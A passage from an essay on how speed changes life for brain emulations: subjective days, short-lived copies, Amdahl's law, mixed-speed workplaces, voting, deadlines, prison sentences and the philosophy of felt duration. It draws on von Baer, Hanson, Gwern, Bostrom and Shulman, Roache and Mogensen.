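There are good reasons for a large machine's controller to run faster than the rule suggests. An excavator's valves and joints have shorter periods than its boom, though automatic controls could manage those. Gravity also sets some of the periods, and these grow only with the square root of length. A load on a 2-metre crane cable takes 2.8 seconds to swing out and back, and one on a 20-metre cable takes nine, so a tenfold increase in length calls for a mind only about three times slower. The controller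 must also react to people who step in front of the machine. An emulation running at a tenth of human speed would need a second or more to do so, and a person walking briskly could cover two metres in that time.

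## What a calendar day is to a mind a thousand times faster

People thought about minds of this speed long before computers. In an 1860 lecture opening the Russian Entomological Society, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how nature would look to a human whose life ran a thousand times faster. The psychologist William James took up the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

### Von Baer's month-long life

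Von Baer argued that people measure time by their own bodies, just as they measure length in feet and hand-widths. His smallest unit was the time a person needs to become aware of a sight or sound, which he put at between a sixth and a tenth of a second, so a human has six to ten moments of experience per second. A rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a human's, and an ox's about half as fast. He supposed that rabbits also sense and move faster than cattle, and so experience more in an hour.

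Von Baer then shortened a human life of 80 years to 29 days and made the pulse and senses a thousand times faster, so that the life would contain as much experience as before. Such a person could easily watch a bullet fly past. In old age he would have seen 29 sunrises. If he was born at new moon, he would remember a second light in the sky that grew during his youth, then shrank and disappeared, and he would expect all later nights to be dark. He would know about winter only from his ancestors' writings, and might doubt them as von Baer's contemporaries doubted reports of ice ages.

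With another thousandfold speedup, life lasts about 42 minutes. Flowers and grass never seem to change. Animals don't visibly move, so an observer can only infer their motion, as humans infer the motion of the stars. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would notice the sun sinking and the air cooling, and predict that the sun would vanish within a generation or two and the cold would end the human race. He would also be deaf to every sound humans hear. Von Baer put the highest audible note at 18,000 vibrations a second, and each of those vibrations would seem to him to last nearly a minute.

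Von Baer also imagined slower lives. To someone who lived 80,000 years, a year would seem to last eight and three-quarter hours, and plants would visibly grow. He concluded that slow observers come closer to the truth, because they see that everything in nature is developing. This suited his lecture, since he wanted his audience of entomologists to study an insect's whole development as well as its showy adult stage. But slowness also hides some facts. In the same lecture, people who live a million times slower than humans see the sun only as a glowing arc across the sky.

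James imagined people who could distinguish 10,000 events a second instead of barely 10. If their lives still held the same number of impressions, they would live for less than a month, and someone born in winter would believe in summer as James's readers believed in the heat of the Carboniferous era. James added that the sun would stand still and that people could only infer the movements of animals. In his lecture, von Baer made the claim about animals only for the 42-minute life. At k = 1,000, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would seem to move 1.4 millimetres per subjective second, about as fast as a snail, and anyone can see a snail move. James was closer to right about the sun, which would move by less than its own width in a subjective day. He also wrote that summers and winters would seem like quarters of an hour to a being a thousand times slower, but each season would seem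 to last a little over two hours.

Von Baer's people make mistakes because they have only one short lifetime of observations and few records. An emulation would remember the life of the person whose brain was scanned and could look up anything humans have written down. A kilo-em of someone who had lived through forty winters would know that summer follows winter, although in January it would have to wait 500 subjective years for July.

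### Four meanings of a day

For a human, a day is one turn of the Earth, a cycle of sleep and waking, a unit of work and a shared date. These roughly coincide because human bodies and societies have adapted to the sun, but they no longer coincide for a mind at k = 1,000.

| Event | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight subjective hours of sleep | 28.8 seconds | 8 hours |
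| One subjective day | 86.4 seconds | 1 day |
| Sunset at the equator | 2.1 minutes | 1.5 days |
| One eight-hour night | 8 hours | 333 days |
| A human office's weekend, Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 64 hours | 7.3 years |
| One cycle of the moon | 29.5 days | 81 years |
| One year | 1 year | 1,000 years |

Day and night would still affect a kilo-em's surroundings. At night, solar panels stop producing power, the air that cools its hardware gets colder, and its human customers go to sleep. But these changes would be more like seasons or the ups and downs of an economy than a daily rhythm. A cloud that shaded a solar farm for ten minutes would cut its output for a subjective week.

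Sleep has to follow subjective time. A group of cells in the human brain acts as a clock, with a chemical cycle slightly longer than 24 hours, and daylight keeps it in step with the sun. In an emulation that reproduced these cells, the cycle would take slightly more than 86.4 seconds. Real daylight could not keep it in step, because each period of light or darkness would last for hundreds of cycles.

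Working hours also follow subjective time, because tiredness does. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, and at k = 1,000 those 12 hours take 43.2 seconds of clock time. If a human manager asked a kilo-em at nine in the morning for a report by five, the kilo-em would have 333 subjective days to write it.

The calendar date is still useful as a common reference, but it is too coarse for everyday appointments because each date covers a thousand subjective days. Two kilo-ems who want to meet at a particular subjective minute have to agree on a clock time to within 0.06 seconds, and ordinary internet time services are accurate enough for that. A human contract that allows thirty days for payment would give a kilo-em 82 subjective years to pay.

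### Virtual daylight and fast sleep

An emulation in virtual reality can have a sun that rises every 86.4 seconds. The computer that draws this world must also run a thousand times faster than usual. At 60 frames per subjective second, it has about 17 microseconds for each frame, or some 33,000 cycles of a 2-gigahertz chip. That may be enough for a good picture if many chips share the work. At k = 1,000,000, each frame would have to be ready in 33 cycles, too few to draw much, however many chips share the work. An emulation at that speed might be limited to text or a scene that rarely changed.

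The emulation could also run at different speeds during work and rest. Hanson expects leisure usually to run faster than work, since an employer wants the worker back soon. Suppose it works for W subjective hours a day at speed k₁ and rests for R subjective hours at speed k₂. Its day then takes

**W / k₁ + R / k₂**

of clock time. With 12 hours of each at k = 1,000, the worker is away half the time. Hanson thinks that emulations' speeds will cluster at levels about eight times apart, so suppose it rests at k = 8,000. The work still takes 43.2 seconds, but the rest takes only 5.4, and the worker is at its desk for 89 percent of the time.

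Under this arrangement, the emulation still gets its full twelve subjective hours of sleep and leisure, and the employer pays little more if a subjective hour costs about the same at both speeds. But each subjective day now takes only 48.6 seconds, which raises the emulation's average speed to about 1,780, and a career of a hundred subjective years ends after 20.5 clock days instead of 36.5. Two colleagues who work side by side but rest at different speeds will soon have lived through different numbers of days since they met.

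Sleep is the easiest part of life to speed up because a sleeping brain needs little from outside. Leisure is harder, since an evening with friends requires the friends to be sped up too. By Hanson's measure of reaction distance, their hardware would have to be within about 2 kilometres of the mind's own at a speedup of k = 8,000.

Moving to faster hardware may also take too long. The transfer described earlier would take 16 seconds even over a thousand parallel links, three times as long as the whole rest period. So the faster processors would need access to the memory that already holds the mind. For short bursts, Hanson suggests that an emulation could instead run its existing hardware faster, if the hardware can absorb enough heat before it needs to cool.

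### Copies that live for one working day

An employer can avoid paying for rest by copying a worker who has just woken up rested. The copy does the day's work and then ends or retires. Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a "spur" and expects spurs to do most of the work in his scenario. Many of their tasks would take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of real time at k = 1,000. A full 12-hour workday would take 43.2 seconds.

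Hanson estimates that using short-lived copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three. A permanent worker who works half of every subjective day must run for 24 subjective hours to provide 12 hours of work, which accounts for a factor of two. Weekends and holidays could raise the factor towards three.

The saving means that the original learns less. If a hundred copies each spend a day on the same kind of repair, the original is no better at it the next morning, because it gets their reports but not their memories. Short-lived copies therefore suit jobs that the original already does well. They also require quick copying. At 16 seconds per transfer, sending a copy to its machine would take longer than the copy would need to do a subjective hour of work. The employer would have to load the machines in advance, or keep a stored copy on each and send only the changes since the last update.

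Such a copy exists for only one working day, but it doesn't experience that day as a whole life because it starts with decades of memories, including thousands of earlier mornings. Von Baer mentions mayflies that live for only hours or minutes after their last moult, and they too have already had a much longer youth. The copy's day differs from an ordinary one mainly in that no night or next day follows it.

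According to Hanson, emulations would regard the end of a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. The original can easily believe this because it goes on living, but the copy has to believe it too, when it is about to end and nobody will remember its afternoon.

### How much of a task speeds up

A fast mind often has to wait for something slow. Suppose a task takes one unit of time at human speed, and a share p of it is thinking that an emulation can speed up. The thinking then takes p/k, while the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The whole task becomes faster by a factor of

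**1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it is sped up.

| Share of the task that speeds up (p) | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 999 |

The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the task that speeds up with the mind. If a tenth of the task does not speed up, a mind at a million times human speed finishes it barely sooner than one at a thousand times.

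Suppose a biologist spends nine days planning an experiment and analysing the results, and one day waiting for bacteria to grow, so p is 0.9. Her emulation at k = 1,000 does the nine days of thinking in 13 minutes, but the bacteria still need 24 hours, so the experiment takes 24 hours and 13 minutes instead of ten days. If the emulation keeps running at full speed, it spends nine subjective days thinking and 2.74 subjective years waiting.

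The emulation can often reduce the waiting by running experiments in parallel. Suppose a project needs twenty such experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that determine what to try next. Preparing for every possible path through three rounds takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments. If all seven can start together, three rounds take one day, and the whole project takes about a week instead of twenty days. The emulation has more than enough time to plan the extra experiments, but their materials cost money. Planning further ahead quickly becomes impractical, because covering ten rounds at once would take 1,023 experiments. Running experiments in parallel also fails if a later one needs bacteria that an earlier one produced.

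Deliveries are harder to reorganise. A kilo-em waits three subjective weeks for a van that takes half an hour to cross a city. Hanson expects such delays to encourage very local production, and to discourage space travel even more. A seven-month voyage to Mars would last nearly 600 subjective years.

### The time chamber

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen asks how useful extra time would be to people cut off from the world. The Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* has a chamber in which two people can live through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speedup. Branwen ignores the limit of two people and looks for practical uses.

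The chamber would have surprisingly few uses. Nobody inside can order a missing part or send an email until the year is over, and no outsider can point out a group's mistakes. People inside also age a year, so a student who came out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates would have spent her best decades earning them. Branwen thinks the chamber would mainly help in races where a head start is worth millions, such as a hedge fund's research. Even there, Amdahl's law limits the gain. A team of programmers could come out with a year of new code, but other people would still have to test it and send it to customers.

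Emulations avoid most of these problems. A fast emulation can use the internet, although a page that loads in one second would take six subjective minutes at k = 365. It can work on something else while it waits, or slow down to human speed. It also doesn't age physically, so it could earn a dozen doctorates and still be young. Branwen suspects that people who doubt the value of fast minds are picturing the chamber.

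The chamber speeds up everything inside it, including matter, which is an advantage this comparison leaves out. Branwen suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, to test whether a clock will last 10,000 years, and to study ageing in monkeys. The biologist's bacteria would grow there in four minutes of outside time. With an emulation, they would still take a day of outside time, because only its thoughts are faster. The chamber would therefore be better for much of experimental science, and an emulation for work that needs thought and regular contact with the world.

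Branwen also applies Amdahl's law to humans who work with fast software. As the software improves, its part of the job takes less time, until the human causes nearly all the remaining delay. An employer in a hurry then gains from replacing the human with any mind that can use the same software faster, even if that mind is worse than the software at every specialised task. Speed is therefore valuable in jobs where most of the delay comes from a person's decisions, but it doesn't help when the delay comes from waiting for bacteria to grow or vans to arrive.

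### Whether the waiting would be unbearable

An online essay describes a hypothetical human-like mind that runs a million times faster than a brain and lives through a subjective year about every 30 seconds. To it, a gigahertz computer would seem to run at a kilohertz, and compiling even a simple program could take a subjective year. The mind would sit in a dark room with a text terminal, since no graphics chip could keep up. It could still write books, and at one per subjective year it would finish one about every 30 seconds.

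One reader objected that a human mind in this position would go mad. A clock second would last more than eleven subjective days, so the mind might wait a month for somebody to finish a sentence. It could chat with a million people at once, but would wait weeks or months for each reply. The reader compared this to solitary confinement and pointed out that few hermits have gone even ten years without human contact, which the mind would live through in less than six minutes of clock time.

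Other readers thought some people would cope, since writers already shut themselves away for long periods. A connection of a gigabyte per second would still deliver a kilobyte per subjective second, enough to download a plain-text book in well under an hour. A programmer tired of waiting for other people to fix a piece of software could copy it and rewrite it alone. Two or three such minds could keep each other company. The critic replied that minds living like this would soon have little in common with humans, which may be true but doesn't show that they would go mad.

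An emulation doesn't have to experience the wait. It can pause until a reply arrives, as a computer program does, or drop to human speed and talk to people normally. At the prices used earlier for present-day hardware, storing a paused mind for a day costs about $1,300, only as much as two subjective minutes of thought. But pausing doesn't make the bacteria grow any faster, so the whole task is still only 9.9 times faster.

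The emulated biologist needs 13 minutes of clock time to do the thinking for one experiment, so it could avoid being idle by rotating through 112 of them. But it would return to each experiment after nearly three subjective years of working on the others, and would have forgotten much of it. An employer could instead make a copy of the biologist for each experiment and pause each copy while the bacteria grow, so that it reads its results with the plan still fresh in its mind.

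These remedies only help an emulation that can use them. If its owner kept it running at a million times human speed with nothing to read and nobody to talk to, it would be in solitary confinement, as the critic feared. Ten subjective years of that would pass in a little over five minutes, probably before anyone outside noticed anything wrong.

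## Living and working among minds of different speeds

A fast emulation would not be isolated if it had colleagues at its own speed, but it would eventually have to deal with someone slower.

### A conversation between a human and a kilo-em

A human's ten-second sentence lasts 10,000 subjective seconds, or 2.8 hours, for a kilo-em, and each word takes nearly seven minutes. The kilo-em would not recognise it as speech, because a voice pitched at 150 vibrations a second would reach it as one vibration every seven subjective seconds, far too low to hear.

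If the kilo-em answered for ten subjective seconds, its speech would last a hundredth of a second in clock time, at a pitch too high for the human to hear. Software could record the answer and play it back slowly, but the kilo-em would wait another 2.8 subjective hours while the human listened.

It could instead drop to human speed for the conversation. A slower emulation could also move to faster hardware and talk at k = 1,000, but a human can't. The table compares these choices for a ten-minute conversation.

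| Arrangement | Clock time | The kilo-em experiences | Its colleagues experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes speed | 10 minutes | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
| The kilo-em drops to human speed | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.9 days |
| The other speaker, an emulation, moves to k = 1,000 | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the kilo-em slows down, it misses a week at work. Speeding up the other emulation avoids this, but the kilo-em may have to wait several subjective hours for that emulation to finish transferring.

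A human and a kilo-em can exchange written messages without either changing speed. A human takes about a minute to read 250 words and two and a half minutes to type a reply of 100, so the kilo-em waits nearly two and a half subjective days for the reply. The kilo-em seems to answer at once, because an hour it spends on its next message takes 3.6 seconds of the human's time. But it can easily write more than she can read. If it spends a subjective year writing a book of 100,000 words, it finishes in 8.8 hours, and she needs almost seven hours to read it.

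### Why speeds would cluster

Hanson expects two emulations who often talk to each other to run at the same speed, so that neither has to wait or switch hardware. Each also has other partners, who have partners of their own, so an emulation at an unusual speed would be mismatched with nearly everybody. He therefore predicts that speeds will cluster around a few standard values. Emulations who deal mainly with humans would stay near human speed (k = 1).

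Hanson gives different ratios between speed levels in different places. In the slides discussed earlier, each level is 16 times as fast as the one below. In the chapter summaries of the revised book, he gives a ratio "near eight". Between human speed and k = 4,096, a ratio of 16 leaves two intermediate levels (16 and 256), while a ratio of 8 leaves three (8, 64 and 512). Hanson adds in the summaries that cities may divide into regions for different speeds.

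The argument about matching does not imply a ratio of either 8 or 16 between speed levels. If the levels are a factor of r apart, an emulation whose best speed falls between two of them has to change its speed by a factor of at most √r to reach the nearer one, which is 4 when r is 16 and about 2.8 when r is 8. Closer levels would suit each job better but leave fewer partners at each level. They would also reduce how much an emulation misses when it visits a slower level. While it spends one subjective hour one level down, its colleagues experience eight hours if the ratio is 8 and sixteen if it is 16.

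Hanson suggests that couples might choose to run at different speeds if employers want somewhat more work from women than from men, or the reverse. If the woman ran twice as fast during working hours, she could do two days' work for each of the man's. They could still share all his evenings, but she would age more than he would between one evening and the next.

### Why managers might run fastest

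One reason Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast is that it reduces the need for coordination. When two tasks have to fit together, a firm can give them to two emulations who confer, or to one emulation running twice as fast. The single emulation may be less skilled at each task and loses some time switching between them, but it doesn't have to explain its work to a partner. This matters most in management and in the design of complex systems. Hanson can imagine a single very fast emulation filling the top thousand management jobs in a large firm.

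In one of his examples, 256 workers and 64 line managers run at human speed under a boss at k = 21. The boss has 21 subjective hours in each clock hour, enough to spend about 20 minutes with each line manager. At human speed, the boss would have less than one minute for each. The line managers would speed up for these meetings so that the boss didn't have to listen to slow speech.

The argument from negotiation is weaker. If two firms have a clock hour to agree on a contract, a negotiator at k = 10 has ten hours to think and one at k = 100 has more than four days. Each firm therefore has a reason to use a faster negotiator than its rival. But if both move to k = 100, they pay ten times as much and neither gains an advantage. A slower negotiator could also refuse so short a deadline, so speed helps here only when the two sides can't take longer.

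Hanson then argues that fast emulations would tend to be rich, because they control how they spend their time and that time is worth more. A boss might own much of its firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. But over a lifetime, a faster worker ends up richer only if its work pays better. If two workers save the same amount per subjective hour, one at k = 1,000 saves ten times as much in a clock month as one at k = 100. After a hundred subjective years of work, both have saved the same amount, but the slower one has collected interest for a clock year instead of 36.5 days.

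Hanson infers that people would treat speed as a mark of rank, because it would go with wealth, success in arguments and senior jobs. Since speeds cluster, the ranks would be distinct, and he describes the result as a class system. He also expects faster emulations to hide their feelings and slower ones to show them. Slowness would make feelings difficult to hide. If a slow emulation winces for half a second, one running eight times faster sees the wince for four seconds and has time to compose its own face. Hanson suggests that bosses might also read their subordinates' emotions directly from the hardware.

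Speed may not be a reliable mark of rank. Hanson says in his own summary that emulations would show off through clever speech more than fast speech, because speed is easy to buy. Anyone could pay to run fast for a minute, so a high speed kept up for years would be better evidence of an important job, but a programmer working alone might have that too. I find the coordination argument persuasive and the class system much more speculative.

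### Why not run everyone fast?

One reader of Hanson's example asked why the whole firm shouldn't run fast. Sixteen workers, four line managers and a boss, all at k = 16, could do as much work as the original 256 workers and 64 line managers. The boss could still spend 15 minutes with each line manager for every hour the manager worked, close to the 20 minutes in Hanson's version. The firm would also have far fewer people to keep informed, with 120 possible pairs among its 16 workers instead of 32,640 among 256.

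Storing 300 fewer minds saves the smaller team about $16,500 an hour at the prices used earlier, on a computing bill of more than $13 million, so storage on disk hardly affects the choice. The reader's case is much stronger on hardware like today's, where a subjective hour gets cheaper as a mind speeds up, until the machine reaches its limit.

Hanson replied that fast minds must live close together to talk naturally, and that land in the middle of a city is expensive. The reader answered that a fast emulation would have plenty of company even in a cheap district, and could run fast by default and slow down for the occasional distant conversation. Hanson responded that a task requires particular people, not just any company. He also expected hardware to be specialised for particular speeds, so slowing down would mean moving, and he thought most tasks are due at a particular time and earn little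 extra for being finished early.

How well the reader's plan works depends on how often the emulation slows down, and how far. If it spends a share f of its subjective time at a lower speed m and the rest at k, its average speed is

**1 / ((1 − f)/k + f/m)**

A kilo-em that spends 1 percent of its subjective time at human speed averages only 91 times human speed, because that 1 percent takes up most of the clock day. If it slows only to 125 times human speed for that 1 percent, it averages about 935. Running fast by default therefore suits an emulation that deals with others at the next speed down, but not one with regular human customers.

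A fast worker who finishes before the due date can start the next job at about the same cost per subjective hour, so Hanson's point about due dates doesn't show that slow workers are better. Slower teams make more sense when a job needs many different skills, such as translating a book into 256 languages, or when its pace depends on machines or people. For other desk work, I think the reader is right, up to the speed at which hardware costs or signal delays begin to rise sharply. This agrees with Hanson's view that a typical emulation would run at about k = 1,000, but it leaves less reason for workers and bosses to run at different speeds.

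### A right to human speed

Today, people who write laws and contracts can assume that everyone involved lives at the same speed. An eight-hour court hearing would last 333 days for a kilo-em. For an emulation whose owner ran it at a thousandth of human speed, the hearing would last 29 seconds, hardly enough time to defend itself.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised this problem in a talk on the ethics of emulation. According to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asked whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", including a right to live in real time so they can deal with non-digital society. A right to run at human speed on request would help both emulations in the courtroom.

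Somebody would have to pay for guaranteed computing time, and the number of people entitled to it could grow very quickly. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that a society of digital minds could not keep a universal safety net for long without regulating reproduction. The same would be true of this guarantee.

### Votes

Copying also makes it hard to give each mind one vote. Bostrom and Shulman write that if a party can mass-produce minds that reliably support it, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They suggest, for example, that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies.

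Hanson thinks equal votes would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. Under equal votes, a party that could afford one emulation at k = 1,000 could instead run a thousand at human speed and get a thousand votes rather than one. This advantage disappears only if N copies at speed k/N together have the same weight as one mind at speed k. That holds for every N only when weight is proportional to k.

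If votes were weighted by speed, a thousand kilo-ems in a city of a million humans would cast half the votes. This weighting removes the incentive for minds to copy themselves to gain votes, but it lets anyone who can pay for more computing buy more influence. Whether a fast mind's interests matter more is a separate moral question.

Officials would also have to check speeds throughout the year, or an emulation could run at k = 1,000 on polling day and at human speed the rest of the time. Hanson concedes that this requires intrusive monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman propose inspecting private computers with a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether anyone has broken the law, and then discards its memories. A similar inspector might help here by reporting only each voter's average speed.

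Even with weighted votes, humans and kilo-ems would have to agree on how often to hold elections. A four-year term lasts 4,000 subjective years for a kilo-em, or forty careers of the length Hanson describes. If kilo-ems voted every four subjective years, humans would face an election every day and a half. The two groups might need separate governments for most matters, and a slower, shared one for decisions that affect both.

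Fast politics could expose humans to the dangers of frequent revolutions, as well as to frequent elections. If a society of kilo-ems had one revolution per subjective century, a human who lived to eighty would see about 800 of them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that human security would require extremely stable peace and lasting economic protections. They think advanced AI might help provide these by enforcing permanent treaties.

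### Deadlines

A contract that gives someone thirty days to respond to a claim is meant to leave enough time to think. For a kilo-em, thirty subjective days take 43 minutes of ordinary time, so a human held to that deadline might miss it during a lunch break. The deadline should therefore be set in the subjective time of whoever has to respond.

An emulation can change its speed. If its debt is due in thirty subjective days, it can pause and never reach the due date. A contract with an emulation therefore also needs a clock-time limit, or a fixed rate for converting subjective days to clock time. Deliveries should always have clock-time deadlines because they don't speed up with the mind.

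Time limits on lawsuits are harder to set, because they protect people on both sides. If the limit is six calendar years, a kilo-em might be sued for something it did 6,000 subjective years earlier. If the limit is six of the kilo-em's years, it expires in less than 53 hours, perhaps before a human victim notices the harm. The calendar limit seems better when the victim is human. As Hanson points out, stored copies of an emulation could show what it knew and intended at the time, so the court wouldn't have to rely on its memory.

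### Prison terms

A kilo-em that spent ten calendar years in prison would serve 10,000 subjective years. A sentence of ten subjective years would take 3.65 calendar days. A prisoner who was paused for ten calendar years would experience none of that time.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache began a debate about prison sentences for sped-up minds after a British court gave a couple at least thirty years in prison for murdering a four-year-old boy. In *Enhanced punishment*, she called this "almost laughably inadequate" and listed ways technology could make punishment more severe. One was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than a brain, so that it served a thousand-year sentence in eight and a half hours. A few more hours could provide centuries of rehabilitation. Running the upload would cost taxpayers much less than keeping a biological prisoner alive for a thousand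 years.

She later added a note that she did not advocate the methods she described. In the original post, she had already doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether uploading transfers a person or only copies them. If it only makes a copy, the person punished remembers the crime but didn't commit it. In *The future of punishment*, she complained that much of the criticism rested on a misunderstanding of her views. She was then working with Sandberg and Hannah Maslen on a paper called "Cyborg justice". The abstract for a University of Oxford seminar, also called *Cyborg justice*, says that punishments depend partly on beliefs about what people are typically like, which technology could change.

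Luke Davies, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, argues that it would be psychological torture for a prisoner to be trapped in their own thoughts because they ran too fast for the outside world. A virtual prison could avoid the mismatch by running as fast as its inmates, but Davies thinks a thousand years of simulated hard labour would also do enough psychological damage to justify a ban. He accepts that it is an empirical question how people would bear such sentences, and says he would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong.

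Sandberg commented under both posts. He doubts that any court could match the badness of a sentence exactly to the crime, because how bad a sentence is depends so much on the prisoner's state of mind. He thinks rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from others are better reasons for punishment than retribution, and points out that extra suffering helps with neither.

These purposes require measuring a sentence in different kinds of time. A judge who wants the prisoner to endure a certain amount should count subjective time. Rehabilitation also depends on the prisoner's subjective time, though it may need visits from people outside. To protect the public, the judge should count time as the possible victims experience it. If a dangerous kilo-em serves ten subjective years and then returns to work among humans, its imprisonment has protected those humans for less than four days.

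Threats of prison might not deter some emulations at any speed. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and suggest the law might have to punish such a group by frustrating its goal, or punish whoever created it. Hanson expects that emulations might use prison less if their law became more efficient.

An ordinary prison term also makes the prisoner miss part of other people's lives. After a thousand subjective years at k = 1,000,000, Roache's prisoner would come home the same day, to children who hadn't aged but whom it might barely remember. A prisoner held at a thousandth of human speed for ten calendar years would feel that less than four days had passed, but its children would have grown up. A sentence can resemble a human one in both how long it feels and how much the prisoner misses only if the prison runs at the speed of the community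 the prisoner will return to.

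## Whether a faster mind experiences more time

An emulation at any speed would find time passing normally in a virtual room that keeps pace with it. A kilo-em's subjective time is only an amount of processing. If time never seems slow to it, it is unclear in what sense it has experienced more time than a human has.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests starting from the fact that time sometimes seems slow or fast to a human. Something in her mind must change when this happens, and we can ask whether other minds normally have more of it. If time drags for a person whenever some quantity in her mind rises, and a kilo-em always has a thousand times as much of that quantity, then the kilo-em may well experience more time, even though it is used to that level.

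### Judged duration and felt duration

Judged duration is how long someone believes an experience lasted, while felt duration is how long it feels as it happens. In Mogensen's example, a person is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that it lasts five. Correcting her belief wouldn't change what the six minutes were like.

An emulation's judged duration is easy to work out. Asked to hold down a virtual button for one second without looking at a clock, a kilo-em will hold it for about a millisecond, because the brain processes it uses to time a second run a thousand times faster than a human's. After one second on the clock, it will believe that nearly 17 minutes have passed. But this shows how long the second felt only if judged duration tracks felt duration, and in humans it often doesn't.

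Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, gave smartphones to 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties or early seventies. Eight times a day for five days, the participants used the phones to estimate the lengths of three short sounds and to produce three sounds of a given length. They then reported how fast time was passing for them compared with the clock, what mood they were in and how much their current activity held their attention.

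Their performance on the sound tasks did not predict how fast time seemed to be passing. Time seemed to pass faster when people were happy or absorbed and slower when they were sad, but mood and activity had almost no effect on the sound tasks. Of 24 statistical tests for such an effect, one was significant, about what chance alone would produce.

The sounds lasted less than two seconds, whereas an afternoon that drags lasts for hours. Mogensen cites later work that again found no relation for sounds of up to half a minute, but did find one for longer periods. Reports about the passage of time can also mislead, because someone who finds that it is later than she thought may say that time flew, even if she felt nothing unusual before she saw the clock. Still, *Physical Time Within Human Time* (2022) gives an example of a longer period, a stay in a waiting room, where time can drag even though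 people later underestimate how long they sat there. So a kilo-em's belief that 17 minutes have passed doesn't show that it felt 17 minutes go by.

### The pace of thought

People who survive accidents often report that everything happened in slow motion. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The car stopped within a few seconds, but to the student it seemed like five minutes.

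The philosophers Arstila (2012, *Time Slows Down during Accidents*) and Phillips (2013) explain such reports by the speed of thought. A person is aware of her thoughts and of the events around her, and senses how fast they run relative to each other. In danger her thoughts speed up, so more of them fit between one event and the next, and the events seem slow. Phillips seems to think she notices the change in relative speed directly. Arstila thinks she notices it through what she can do, such as how often she can shift her attention while her car is still sliding.

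A kilo-em watching the human world would be in this state all the time, with nearly 17 minutes of thought between two ticks of a clock. In a virtual room running at its own speed, however, both its thoughts and the events around it are a thousand times faster, so the ratio between them is the same as it is for a human. If felt duration consists in that ratio, the kilo-em feels no more time pass than a human does during the same events.

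Phillips also describes slowed time as an unusually large amount of mental activity within a period of objective time. By that measure, a kilo-em has a thousand times as much mental activity as a human in every clock second, whatever it is watching. The two descriptions match for a driver in danger, because the car doesn't speed up along with her thoughts, but they differ for an emulation whose surroundings speed up too.

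The amount of mental activity is hard to measure because thoughts have no natural unit. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The lack of a unit is a serious obstacle to comparing a human with a hummingbird, but a much smaller one to comparing a human with her own emulation. If both have the same thoughts in the same order, we can match those thoughts one to one without a unit, and the kilo-em has them in a thousandth of the time.

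### What falling people could see

If time slowed down in an emergency as it does in a film, people should be able to see details that are normally too quick for them. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* by dropping people backwards from a tower at an amusement park in Dallas. They fell 31 metres into a net in about two and a half seconds.

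Each person wore a display on the forearm that alternated between a number and its negative image. When the two alternate fast enough, they blend and nobody can read the number. The experimenters first found the cycle length at which this happened for each person, which averaged 47 milliseconds in daylight and 33 at night. For the fall, they shortened the cycle by another 6 milliseconds. Anyone whose vision had sped up enough would be able to read the number.

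Seven people also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall took. On average, they gave an imagined fall 2.17 seconds before jumping and their own fall 2.96 seconds afterwards, which is 36 percent longer. If their vision had sped up by 36 percent, they should have read about 79 percent of the digits. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear creates richer memories, which make the fall seem longer afterwards.

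Arstila and Phillips can accept the result, because faster thought doesn't require sharper vision. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four explanations for slowed time: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores more. He says that Arstila and Phillips reject the first and the last. They favour faster processing, possibly with more sampling. The result of the fall is therefore evidence against sharper senses, but it doesn't show whether the cause is faster thought or richer memory.

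Survivors mostly reject the memory explanation. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* mentions an unpublished poll covering 280 such experiences, in which 87 percent of respondents believed that time had really slowed during the event. But a vivid memory could produce the same conviction. Fear in the laboratory has weaker effects. In *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020), people who expected an electric shock did not reliably overestimate durations or get better at telling them apart.

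A fast emulation might still experience more than a human in the same time. Fear did not speed up the falling people's vision, but a speedup makes every process in an emulation faster. With a fast enough camera, a kilo-em would see each cycle of the display last more than 25 subjective seconds and could easily read the number. However, the experiment shows that people can remember an event as longer without having perceived more of it, which is a reason to be cautious about what an emulation says afterwards.

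### The actions that seem possible

Another philosopher, Prosser (2016), holds that time seems slow when a person perceives more possible actions in a given interval. According to Mogensen, Prosser assumes that people perceive things partly in terms of what they could do about them, so a falling cup looks catchable or out of reach.

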